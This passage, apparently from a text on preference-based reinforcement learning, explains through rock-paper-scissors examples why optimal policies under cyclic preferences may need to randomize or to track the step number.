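2. The expected margin is linear in each player's table. By the minimax theorem, the highest margin that the first player can guarantee equals the lowest margin to which the second can hold the first.
3. Swapping the players changes the sign of the margin, so this common value must be 0. Some policy therefore guarantees a margin of at least 0 against every rival, which makes it optimal.

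An optimal stationary policy may have to randomize. Suppose one state has three actions, rock, paper and scissors. Paper beats rock, scissors beats paper and rock beats scissors, each by a margin of 1. Always playing rock loses to always playing paper, and the other two deterministic stationary policies lose in the same way. Playing each action with probability 1/3 has a margin of 0 against every policy, so it is optimal. Playing rock, paper and scissors in turn gives the same long-run frequencies, so an agent that can keep track of the step doesn't have to randomize.

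This preference breaks one-way independence as well as transitivity. Paper beats rock, but if we mix each half and half with scissors, the paper mixture loses to the rock mixture by 1/4.

In one experiment in the 2026 paper, a simulated walking robot has cyclic preferences of this kind, in which height beats speed, speed beats stability and stability beats height. The optimal policy spends a third of its time with each feature dominant. In general, the weights needn't be equal. If an agent chooses repeatedly among X, Y and Z, and its margin is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, the optimal policy chooses Y about 92% of the time and the others about 4% each.

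Without the unichain condition, even a randomized stationary policy may not be optimal. Suppose rock, paper and scissors are now states, and the agent starts in rock. It can stay in rock or move to paper. From paper it can stay or move to scissors, where it must remain. A stationary policy that leaves a state with any positive probability eventually leaves it for good. Every stationary policy therefore eventually settles in one state, and it loses to a policy that settles in another. A policy that uses the step number can be optimal. It leaves rock at the first step with probability 2/3, leaves paper at the second step with probability 1/2, and then stays where it is, so it ends up in each state with probability 1/3.
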